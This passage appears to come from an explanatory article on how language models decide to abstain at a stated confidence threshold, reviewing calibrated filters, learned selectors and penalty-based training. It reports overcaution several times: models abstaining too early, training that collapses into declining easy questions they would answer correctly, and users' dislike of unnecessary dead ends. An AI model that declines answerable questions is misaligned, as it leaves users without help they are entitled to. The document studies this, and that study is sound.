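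Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions without any intervention. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma answered nearly three times as many questions under the high-confidence push as under the low-confidence one, but its accuracy on them was only slightly lower, at 54% compared with 59%. The additional answers were almost as accurate as the others, which suggests that Gemma was not very good at recognizing its own errors.

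The experiment is strong evidence that something inside the model controls abstention and that researchers can change it. It's less clear that this is purely confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability of the abstention option, so the difference in activity may include a general tendency to choose that option. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to answering, but that is nearly the same as abstaining less.

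The models' decisions also depended partly on their verbal confidence. Kumaran and colleagues asked each model to rate an earlier answer in words, such as "likely" or "almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the adjusted probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for those probabilities.

#### Stated thresholds

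In the last part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told four models to rate their confidence silently and then abstain if it was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but none followed it exactly.

A model that is 80% confident and follows the rule should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. The table shows the actual switch point, estimated from the fitted curves as the threshold at which the model abstains half the time.

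| Model | Threshold at which an 80% confident model abstains half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% |

All four models switched to abstaining too early. GPT-4o was the most cautious. Moon points out that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Its switch was also very gradual. For an answer with 80% confidence, the fitted chance of abstaining rises from 20% at a threshold of about 3% to 80% at a threshold of about 89%. Raising the threshold by 10 percentage points improved the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers by only about 1 percentage point.

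A compliant model's decision should depend only on its confidence and the threshold. DeepSeek looks close to compliant in the table, but its decisions also depended on the question's difficulty. At the same measured confidence, it switched between answering and abstaining at a threshold about 32 points higher for the easiest questions than for the hardest.

### Reconciling the two studies

The studies partly measure different things. A model can abstain based on its confidence without adjusting to the number in the prompt. For example, a model that always abstained below 77% confidence would show a strong link between confidence and abstention in Kumaran and colleagues' study, but no response to t in Moon's.

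Neither that nor the wider range of thresholds can explain why Kumaran's models responded to stated thresholds and Moon's didn't. On the fitted curve for GPT-4o, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increases abstention by about 27 percentage points for an answer with 80% confidence. Moon's checkpoints showed no increase over the same range.

Model size probably matters, since three of the four models in the Kumaran study were much larger than any that Moon tested. But Gemma 3 27B responded to the threshold, and Moon's two 32B models did not. The task was also easier in the Kumaran study. The model only had to output a number from 1 to 5, and it was prompted to rate its confidence and then compare that rating with the threshold. Abstaining also meant asking an all-knowing adviser for help, which models may choose more readily than giving no answer.

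Gemma's results show how much a prompt's wording can matter. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. With this prompt, Gemma responded strongly to the threshold. Choosing the prompt this way was reasonable for finding out whether Gemma could respond, but the result overstates how well an untested prompt is likely to work.

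The two studies suggest that some models can roughly follow a threshold, given a suitable prompt and a simple task, but neither study found a model that followed it precisely. Running both prompts on both sets of models and questions would show how much of the difference in results comes from the prompts, the models and the questions.

### Behavioral calibration

Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioral calibration for making the right decision at every stated threshold. A behaviorally calibrated model abstains whenever its probability of being correct is below the threshold t. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly has "greater than" here.) The model never has to state that probability. It should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, so it might answer "1869" at a threshold of 50% and "in the 1860s" at 90%.

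One suggested way to check whether a model follows the threshold is to compare its accuracy and error rates across different thresholds. Because this tests results, it can catch an overconfident model that Moon's definition would accept.

Average accuracy isn't enough to show that a model follows the threshold, because it can be above the threshold even when the model answers questions it should decline. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at t = 0.75, with a 99% chance of being right on each of the first 50 and a 60% chance on each of the other 50. Its average accuracy is 79.5%, which is above the threshold. But with a penalty of 3, it gains 48 points on average from the first 50 questions and loses 30 on the other 50, so it should have declined those.

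The questions a model drops as the threshold rises can expose the problem. If it answers a question at t = 0.75 and declines it at t = 0.9, its chance of being right should be between 75% and 90%. Suppose the model above answers all 100 questions at t = 0.75 and only the first 50 at t = 0.9. It got only 60% of the other 50 right, so it should have declined them at t = 0.75 too. This check requires enough questions, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 50 questions is about 7 percentage points.

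It is also easy to miss when a model declines questions it should answer. A model that answers 10 questions with 99% accuracy passes any test of average accuracy on the questions it answers, even if it declined 90 others that it would have got right 95% of the time. To detect this, the evaluator has to make the model answer the declined questions too.

### A checklist

1. Ask the same questions at three or more thresholds, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and in at least two wordings. Abstention should rise with the threshold in both.
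2. Add and remove a line that names the abstention reply, and compare its effect with that of the threshold.
3. Count the questions that the model declines at a lower threshold and answers at a higher one. Repeat one threshold unchanged to see how many decisions flip anyway.
4. Give the model the probability that its answer is correct, and check whether it gives the answer only when that number is above the threshold.
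5. Make the model answer everything in a separate run. Check the accuracy of the answers it withheld and of those it dropped between one threshold and the next.
6. Read a sample of the abstentions, count cut-off replies separately, and repeat the main comparisons with a second reliable grader.

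## Building a system that keeps to the threshold

Few models reliably follow a threshold stated in the prompt. A developer can instead apply the threshold in code that releases an answer only when a confidence score exceeds t, or train the model with the wrong-answer penalty in its reward.

### Filtering answers by confidence

Terven and colleagues built a confidence filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It works in four steps.

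1. The model gives its best short answer. The prompt tells it not to abstain, so there is nearly always a candidate to judge.
2. A second prompt shows the model the question and the candidate and asks whether the candidate is correct, "True" or "False". The software reads the scores the model gives these two words and takes the difference, z. When z is 0 the words are equally likely, and when z is positive "True" is more likely. Converting z into a probability gives P(True).
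3. The software turns z into a calibrated confidence with the formula 1/(1 + e^−(αz + β)). The researchers found α and β by fitting the formula to 500 questions with known answers.
4. The system gives the candidate if its calibrated confidence exceeds t. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

Suppose z is 3 for the candidate "1869", which makes P(True) 95%. If the fitting produced α = 0.4 and β = −0.3, the calibrated confidence is 71%. The system therefore gives the answer at a threshold of 65% and withholds it at 85%.

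Calibration turned a net loss of points into a net gain. The researchers tested the filter at those two thresholds on 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. With raw P(True), the system answered 71% of the questions, got 36% of its answers wrong, and scored lower than if it had always abstained. With calibrated confidence, it answered 20.2% of the questions, got 23.0% of its answers wrong, and scored above zero.

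Raising the threshold t in a filter of this kind only removes answers, so the filter never answers a question at a higher threshold that it declined at a lower one. But it may remove right answers and keep wrong ones. Calibration doesn't fix this, because it changes the confidence attached to each answer without changing how the answers rank. A right answer had a higher score than a wrong one 78% of the time both before and after calibration.

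### A learned selector

To improve the order, Terven and colleagues added a separate scorer, which they call a selector. It is a small add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts whether an answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 labelled candidate answers, four for each of 2,000 training questions, and left the model that writes the answers unchanged. They then calibrated the selector on the same 500 questions as before.

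The selector ranked right answers above wrong ones 85% of the time. Averaged over the two thresholds, coverage on TriviaQA rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The selector scored higher than the filter in all three training runs.

The selector did better because it could learn new signs of a wrong answer from the question and the candidate answer, not just because it had more labels. When the researchers used the same 8,000 labels to refit the formula for the original score, the results hardly changed.

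The table gives the results for each threshold, with scores converted to the penalty scale. It also includes NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

| Questions | Threshold t | System | Answered | Wrong among answers | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | Filter | 40.2% | 23.0% | +13.8 |
| TriviaQA | 65% | Selector | 41% | 16.2% | +22.0 |
| TriviaQA | 85% | Filter | 0.1% | 0% | +0.1 |
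| TriviaQA | 85% | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% | +5.2 |
| NQ-Open | 65% | Filter | 21.2% | 63.2% | −17.1 |
| NQ-Open | 65% | Selector | 14.7% | 45.7% | −4.5 |
| NQ-Open | 85% | Filter | 0.2% | 100% | −1.1 |
| NQ-Open | 85% | Selector | 4.3% | 33.8% | −5.4 |

Almost all of the selector's extra coverage on TriviaQA came from the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000. At 65%, the selector answered about as many questions as the filter but made fewer errors.

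### When the questions change

On NQ-Open, both systems scored below zero at both thresholds. Every answer the filter released at t = 65% had a calibrated confidence above 65%, but only 37% of those answers were right. The researchers had fitted α and β to TriviaQA and used them unchanged on NQ-Open, where the model makes more mistakes. A z of 3, which meant a 71% chance of being right on TriviaQA, could mean a much lower chance on NQ-Open.

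The selector did better at ranking answers. On NQ-Open, it scored right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time, compared with 65% for the original score. But a good ranking only gives the order in which to release answers, and setting the cutoff still requires reliable probabilities.

Some of the shortfall may come from grading, because the software accepted only answers that matched a listed reference. A reviewer who checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found 40 correct ones that the software had marked wrong, 19 of them from NQ-Open. Correcting these brought the selector's average score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not clearly above it. The selector's advantage on TriviaQA barely changed.

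Moon tested a similar filter on the 12 small checkpoints from the compliance study and compared it with the prompt line that includes "I abstain" as a possible reply. The scores below are averages on the penalty scale.

| Threshold t | Answered with filter | Answered with prompt line | Filter, points per 100 questions | Prompt line, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 7% | +18 | +5 |
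| 75% | 17% | 9% | +5 | +3 |
| 90% | 4% | 8% | +1 | −5 |

At t = 50%, the filter did better on all 12 checkpoints. Its lead at 75% could be due to chance. A perfect filter would release every right answer and no wrong ones, scoring about 47 points at each threshold. Moon's filter therefore scored about 39% of the possible points at the lowest threshold and about 2% at the highest.

The filter probably did better at 50% because it answered more questions. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer.

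For these results, the filter was calibrated on the same set of questions it was tested on, although it never used a question's own label. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, it answered 29% of the questions at t = 75% and scored below always abstaining. Calibration on PopQA made the filter too cautious on TriviaQA, but it still beat the prompt line at t = 50%.

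If developers can't get labels for the questions their users will ask, calibrating on harder questions is safer than calibrating on easier ones, because the likely error is then underconfidence, which can't bring the expected score below zero.

Calibration needs few labels by machine-learning standards. For the final version of OLMo 3 at t = 75%, Moon found that the filter lowered the score by about 4 points per 100 questions when calibrated on 100 labels, raised it by about 2 with 200, and raised it by just under 4 with all 2,540. This result comes from one small model and one pair of datasets, so other systems may need more labels.

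### Training with the penalty as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several responses to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues used the penalty scale instead and trained a separate model for each value of c.

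They tried this on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, using a model with 4 billion parameters. The table shows the results on 2,538 problems kept out of training.

| Training penalty c | Threshold t | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
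| 2 | 67% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as abstention rose to 34%. The figures may be slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep.

The answers lost between one penalty and the next give a rough check on whether the extra caution was sensible. The share of them that were right should lie between the two penalties' confidence thresholds. Per 100 problems, the model for c = 10 gave 19.0 fewer right answers and 2.5 fewer wrong ones than the model for c = 5, so about 88% of the lost answers were right. This is between the thresholds of 83% and 91%. From c = 1 to c = 2, about 90% of the lost answers were right, which is above both thresholds. The second model was therefore too cautious, and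 the first scored slightly higher even at a penalty of 2.

Choosing a model that doesn't match the penalty can greatly lower the score. At a penalty of 10, the model for c = 10 averaged 39 points per 100 problems, while the model for c = 0 lost 20. When there was no penalty, the c = 10 model averaged 64 points and the c = 0 model averaged 89.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With c = 1, it abstained on about 10% of easy puzzles and 60% of hard ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. With c = 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

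Even at c = 20, abstaining on every puzzle was far from the best policy. The model trained at c = 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at that penalty, so a model could answer many puzzles safely. Training at c = 20 did not produce one that did.

### Why training can collapse into abstention

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mechanical explanation. Suppose a model answers nearly every question, getting 95% right in the easy half and 30% in the hard half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 4. An answer then gains 0.75 points on average in the easy half and loses 2.5 in the hard half.

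Ideally, the model would learn to abstain only on the hard half, but a general reluctance to answer is quicker to learn. Because the losses outweigh the gains, training increases this reluctance, and the model starts to abstain on easy questions too.

It then has trouble recovering. Let r be the probability that the model answers a question it would get right with probability p. The push that training gives to the tendency to answer is proportional to

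r(1 − r) × [p − (1 − p)c].

The part in square brackets is the expected score for answering, so on an easy question the push is correctly toward answering. But its strength depends on r(1 − r), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so the push is about 250 times weaker in the second case. A model that never tries the easy questions therefore gets no evidence that it would have been right.

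As a safeguard, developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, r(1 − r), so it also disappears when the model stops answering. Meanwhile the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like steady progress to a developer who watches only the reward.

The researchers produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters by training it on a deliberately chosen mix of easy and hard questions. On 500 new easy questions, the model was still right about 95% of the time when forced to answer. But its median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. Removing the reward signal for the hard questions prevented the collapse.

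Collapse isn't always permanent. A model with 7 billion parameters answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then started answering again. Che and colleagues ran this test only once, and few developers would wait that long.

The logic puzzles fit this account in part. The model for c = 0 got 84% of the puzzles right, and a model with that accuracy loses points by answering everything once the penalty exceeds about 5. At c = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300. At c = 20, the model never recovered. Mohamadi and colleagues switched off the KL penalty for these runs, so only the vanishing reward signal can explain what happened.

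A developer can check for the risk of collapse before training by making the model answer every question and computing its average score at the chosen penalty. If the score is negative, collapse is possible but not certain. On MATH, always answering would also have lost points at c = 10, but that model kept answering most problems. The risk is smaller at c = 1 because a model only has to be right half the time to break even. This may be one reason TruthRL, which uses fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, reduced errors without a collapse.

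#### How rescaling changes the penalty

Some training methods also replace the intended penalty by accident. They subtract the average score of a group of responses from each response's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains seven abstentions, which score 0, and one answer. If the answer is right, it scores 1. The group's average is then 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer's rescaled score is (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65. If the answer is wrong and c = 9, it scores −9, the average is −1.125 and the standard deviation is 2.98, so the rescaled score is about −2.65. After rescaling, a right answer gains exactly as much as a wrong one loses, as if c were 1.

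For a model that rarely answers, this rescaling lowers the threshold from 90% to 50%. Leaving out the division, as Terven and colleagues did, solves this.

### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is awkward when users have different needs. Mohamadi and colleagues therefore tried to train one model that adapts to the penalty stated in its prompt. For each MATH problem, they drew the penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the range, compared with 34 for the separate models.

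A model that behaves the same way at every penalty earns the same average reward as it would at the average penalty, which is (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6. It can therefore do fairly well by ignoring the penalty in the prompt and using a single threshold of 78%, which explains the weak response. The changing penalty then acts mostly as noise in the reward. A model that the researchers trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one that saw the actual penalties.

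Terven and colleagues identify another obstacle. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question and never abstains. On their scale, a right answer scores 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65 at t = 65%, compared with 0.15 and −0.85 at t = 85%. The difference is 1 point at both thresholds, and training compares each response with the average of the others, so the threshold cancels out. The model can learn which answers were better, but not that abstaining would have been better still, because the group contains no abstention to compare them with.

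Their own reinforcement-learning experiments were inconclusive. They tried larger comparison groups, more thresholds per question, and a reward that depended on the threshold in the prompt. Each change raised the average TriviaQA score, but not in every training run, and all the effects could have been due to chance. The best version also scored lower than the simple calibrated filter, and its coverage fell by only 2 percentage points when t rose from 65% to 85%. Each run used just 504 questions, so a larger run might succeed.

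Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (This group, mostly at ByteDance, is not the Wu and colleagues who tested models on random bets.) They drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). After training, the model's refusals hardly depended on t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

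The researchers blame a noisy training signal, but the range of thresholds may have contributed. The penalty, t/(1 − t), grows so fast as t approaches 1 that its average between 0 and 1 is infinite. If a model ignores t, the penalty therefore strongly favors refusing almost everything. The researchers' training method rescales scores within each group, which would weaken this effect.

#### Learning the decision from examples

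Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of good decisions rather than with rewards. Each example gave the answer if the calibrated filter's confidence in it was above the threshold t, and "I don't know" otherwise. The training prompts used thresholds of 50% and 90%.

The model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 31% of the test questions at t = 50%, but only 17% at t = 30%, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at t = 60% and 1% at t = 75%. One likely reason is that almost all the training examples at t = 90% were abstentions, so they taught the model little about where the cutoff lay between 50% and 90%.

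Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt was also enough to raise the share of questions the model answered at t = 75% from 1% to more than 90%.

A second version, trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, was more consistent. It answered 64% of the questions at t = 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training, but still didn't beat abstaining at 75%. The same line about short replies again made it answer almost everything. The original two-threshold training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which gained about 9 points per 100 questions at t = 75%. The failure on OLMo 3 may therefore not be typical, but Moon ran the Qwen test only once, so its success might not repeat.

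### Training the confidence instead of the decision

Wu and colleagues did better when they removed the threshold from the prompt. Their model answers every question and states a confidence, s, and ordinary code then compares s with t. To train it, they worked out how each answer would have scored at every threshold between 0 and 1 and took the average. When all thresholds count equally, the reward is

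2s − s² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one.

If a model states confidence s and its chance of being right is p, its expected reward is 2ps − s², which is highest when s = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by stating 100%. Like certainty-based marking, this is a proper marking scheme, but it uses a continuous scale instead of three levels.

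The method also avoids the collapse, because every response in training contains an answer whose result the model can learn from. Che and colleagues recommend the same approach. When they applied it to the mix of questions that had made their other models stop answering, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%.

They also warn against rewarding accurate confidence alone, because a model could then earn full marks by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward therefore also needs a bonus for right answers, which they argue should weigh more than the confidence score. Wu and colleagues weighted the two equally, which gives the model little reason to improve on questions it almost always gets wrong.

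On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary training solved 36%. Its stated confidence was so inflated that with a 50% cut-off it would have scored about −25 points per 100 problems at c = 1. The model with trained confidence solved 40% and scored about +18.

The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable skill because training on mathematics also made the model's confidence more accurate on factual questions. But the model could answer only 6% of the questions correctly, and with a 50% cut-off its score at c = 1 improved from about −80 to about −40 points per 100 questions. Anyone using it for factual questions would have to recalibrate it on such questions.

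#### Trained confidence compared with separate models

Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separate MATH models with a model whose confidence they had trained by a similar method. The two approaches scored about the same when wrong answers had no penalty. The separate models scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems at c = 1, about 4 more at c = 2 and c = 5, and 18.6 more at c = 10.

Poor calibration explains part of the last gap. Raising the cut-off from 83% to 91% removed 38.2 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. Those answers were 92% accurate, so keeping them would have raised the system's score even at c = 10, from 17 to about 23. The separate model scored 35, so calibrating the confidence on labelled problems might have closed about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that training for one high penalty has an advantage, at least on problems like these.

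### Choosing a method

Most developers should start with a calibrated filter. It needs a few hundred labelled questions, works at any threshold, and leaves the model unchanged. The developer should label questions of the kind the system will receive, and set some aside to check that the filter scores higher than always abstaining.

P(True) requires the scores the model gives to individual words, which companies that sell access to closed models don't always provide. A developer without these scores could instead calibrate the model's stated confidence, or the share of repeated answers that agree. These signals may rank answers less well, but the rest of the method is the same.

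A learned selector makes sense when thousands of labelled answers are available and the filter releases too few answers at the required threshold. Selectors train fairly quickly. The three that Terven and colleagues built took less than two hours in total on one machine, while their 12 reinforcement-learning runs took almost 24 hours. Because a selector uses only the question and the candidate answer, it could in principle check answers from a closed model too, though the researchers didn't test this.

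Training with the penalty is most attractive when errors are very harmful, the penalty will stay the same, and software can check the answers to thousands of training problems. Mathematics and some kinds of programming meet these conditions. The developer also needs full access to the model and should track coverage during training, because coverage can collapse without the reward revealing it. If the threshold will vary, training the model's confidence estimates and applying a calibrated cut-off is better than training the model to follow a number in its prompt.

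A system is easier to update for new kinds of questions if the cut-off is kept outside the model. If users start asking about a new subject, the developer can label a few hundred new questions and refit the calibration in minutes, whereas a model trained to be cautious needs more training. Someone has to keep checking a sample of released answers to notice the change in time. With 100 answers that are 80% accurate, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a failure as large as the one on NQ-Open.

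A system can also end up answering below its threshold if it asks the model again after an abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest doing this because a new attempt may succeed. On the logic puzzles, up to 64 attempts cut the abstentions of the model for c = 1 from 19.5% to 0.5% and raised its right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%. Of every 19 abstentions replaced, about 15 became right answers and 4 became errors. Per 100 puzzles, that gains about 11 points at c = 1 but would lose about 25 at c = 10. A developer who needs 91% confidence should therefore pass such questions to a person or a more accurate system instead of asking again until the model answers.

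## Whether one threshold can serve every user

A company that runs a public chatbot has to choose a threshold for people with very different needs. If someone settling a bet and a pharmacist checking a dose type the same question, a single threshold gives them both the same reply, even though an error does far more harm in the pharmacy.

### Losses from a mismatched threshold

Suppose a quiz player loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, so c = 1 and their threshold is 50%. A pharmacist loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, so c = 9 and their threshold is 90%. Both use a system whose confidence is accurate and spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

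A system with threshold s answers a share 1 − s of the questions, with an average accuracy of (1 + s)/2 on those it answers. Each user's average score then follows from the identity for average scores.

At a threshold of 90%, the system answers 10% of the questions and gets 95% of those right. The quiz player averages 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.09 points per question. They would average 0.25 with a threshold of 50%, so the higher threshold reduces their average score by almost two thirds.

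The pharmacist does best with a 90% threshold, which gives an average score of 0.05. At 50%, the system answers half the questions and gets a quarter of those wrong, so the pharmacist averages 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.9)/0.1 = −0.75, much worse than the 0 they would get without the system.

In general, a user whose own threshold is u loses

(s − u)² / (2(1 − u))

points per question compared with a system set to u. Because the gap is squared, small mismatches do little harm. Someone who needs 80% and gets 75% loses only 0.006 points. But the same gap does more harm to careful users, because 1 − u is smaller for them. A gap of 40 percentage points loses the quiz player 0.16 points and the pharmacist 0.80.

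A user's expected score can fall below zero only if the threshold is too low for that user. In this example, the pharmacist loses points with any system that has a threshold below 80%.

### The best single compromise

If both users must share a threshold, the best one comes from averaging their penalties. When the system is p sure of an answer, giving it is worth p − (1 − p) to the quiz player and p − 9(1 − p) to the pharmacist. The average is

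p − 5(1 − p),

which is above zero when p is more than 5/6. The compromise penalty is therefore c = 5, and the threshold is about 83%. This holds however the system's confidence is spread, because the calculation applies to each question separately.

Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 70%, which is too low.

| System's threshold | Quiz player | Pharmacist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
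| 50% | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| 83% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Each user's own | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Even the best compromise gets only 56% of the points that separate thresholds would.

A few very careful users can raise the shared threshold considerably. If 99 users have a penalty of 1 and one has a penalty of 99, the average penalty is 1.98, which raises the threshold from 50% to 66%.

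The threshold with the best average score can also leave a minority worse off than having no system. If nine in ten users are quiz players, the average penalty is 1.8 and that threshold is 64%. Quiz players then average 0.23 points and pharmacists average −0.28. To keep pharmacists from losing points on average, the company would have to raise the threshold to 80%, which would cut the quiz players' average to 0.16.

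#### Comparing one person's gains with another's

The compromise of averaging the penalties assumes that a right answer is equally valuable to everyone, because the penalty scale gives every user 1 point for one. Suppose instead that a right answer saves the quiz player 1 minute and the pharmacist 10, while a wrong answer loses the quiz player 1 minute and the pharmacist 90. Together they gain 11 minutes from a right answer and lose 91 from a wrong one, which gives a penalty of 8.3 and a threshold of 89%.

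The choice of scale therefore matters for a group, although it makes no difference to one person's decisions. On the scale that gives 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the difference between right and wrong is 1 point for every user. Averaging on that scale gives a compromise threshold equal to the average of the users' thresholds, which is 70% for these two users. Neither scale is correct in itself, so someone has to decide how much each user's gains and losses should count.

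### What OpenAI's ranking leaves open

Kalai and colleagues write that the true value of a response is "context specific and subjective". In their *Nature* article, they note that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than getting an elevator's capacity wrong, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. Their argument for penalties therefore doesn't depend on one penalty being right for everyone. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's three coauthors, said in a talk on the work that the target confidence could change with the context.

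The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Ranking right answers above silence and silence above wrong answers doesn't determine a confidence threshold. The order is the same whether the wrong-answer penalty is 0.01 or 1,000, so it fits any threshold above 0% and below 100%. The Model Spec calls for more caution when a wrong answer could do serious harm, but it doesn't quantify this either.

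Hedged answers are useful because they give the system a third option besides answering confidently and staying silent. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point if confident and 0.7 if hedged, a wrong answer loses 3 points if confident and 1 if hedged, and silence scores 0. A hedged answer is then better than silence above 59% confidence, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one above 87%. Without hedging, the system would have a single threshold of 75%. With hedging, the same reply can serve some users who need different levels of certainty, provided they treat a hedged answer differently from a confident one.

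### The commercial objection

Wei Xing argued in The Conversation in 2025 that users would leave a chatbot that often abstains. If so, a company that adopted a high confidence threshold would lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot guessed, even if its own chatbot was better for them.

The objection is plausible partly because people see every abstention but only some errors. Suppose the pharmacist notices one wrong answer in three. They will then judge the system as if the penalty were 3 instead of 9, and prefer a threshold of 75%. At that setting, they lose 0.06 points per question, though the system seems useful to them. A company that sets its threshold by user ratings or by how many users stay may therefore set it too low.

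OpenAI's product changes are some evidence that users dislike unhelpful caution. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. In January 2026, the company also shortened some thinking times after observing that users preferred faster responses.

But this is weak evidence that users prefer wrong answers to none. The update removed dead ends that OpenAI considered unnecessary, which could include refusals of harmless requests, and it was also meant to make answers more accurate. A user can reasonably object to a chatbot declining questions it could have answered and still want it to decline those it can't answer.

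It also matters how often a careful chatbot would have to abstain in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini abstained on more than half of the questions in SimpleQA, but that test asks about many obscure facts. Many everyday questions are easier, and a chatbot with a search tool can look up others. The objection is strongest for a general chatbot whose users can easily switch and rarely discover its mistakes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic assistant has more reason to measure errors and pay for a system that makes fewer.

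### Defaults by domain and thresholds inferred from context

A company could set a separate default for each domain, such as 50% for trivia and 90% for medicine. This is simple, but it helps less the more people's needs differ within a domain. A student revising pharmacology and a pharmacist filling a prescription may ask the same medical question but need different thresholds.

The system could instead infer the threshold from the conversation, since the pharmacist might mention a patient. It could then set different thresholds for people who ask about the same subject, but it would have to judge the stakes correctly. On UtilityBench, telling models to consider the harm of a wrong answer had an uneven effect.

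Both approaches effectively sort users into groups, so the same arithmetic shows how good the sorting has to be. The table assumes equal numbers of quiz players and pharmacists, with confidence again spread evenly.

| Sorting | Thresholds for the two groups | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% for everyone | 0.083 |
| 80% correct | 50% and 90% | 0.054 |
| 80% correct, thresholds adjusted | 72% and 88% | 0.099 |
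| 95% correct, thresholds adjusted | 58% and 90% | 0.130 |
| 100% correct | 50% and 90% | 0.150 |

If the system sorts 80% of users correctly and gives each group its ideal threshold, the result is worse than one threshold for everyone. One pharmacist in five gets the quiz player's threshold, and the losses outweigh the other users' gains. The system can avoid this by basing each group's threshold on the average penalty of the people actually in it. The group labelled as quiz players then has an average penalty of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, so its threshold is 72%. Even then, the system achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement.

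### A setting the user controls

Users know their own needs best, so they could choose the threshold themselves. ChatGPT already has a similar control for thinking time, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 so users could choose between faster and more thorough answers.

A control that lets users set how cautious the model is would be hard to use, because few people know what confidence threshold they need and the right one can change from one question to the next. It might help to ask users how many right answers would make up for a wrong one, since that number is the penalty. Users who never change the setting would still get the company's default.

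The system also has to respond properly to the threshold setting. A calibrated filter does this by design, but several attempts to train one model to follow many thresholds in its prompt have failed or made it respond only weakly. He, He and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 30,000 questions, with a different target in each prompt.

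Like Terven and colleagues, they stopped dividing each group's scores by its standard deviation. This left the original penalties at full strength, so they also multiplied all the rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b and raised b gradually from 0 to 1. Training began on the penalty scale, where high targets have a strong effect, and ended on the steadier scale of 1 − t, 0 and −t. At any value of b, the best decision is to answer when confidence is above t.

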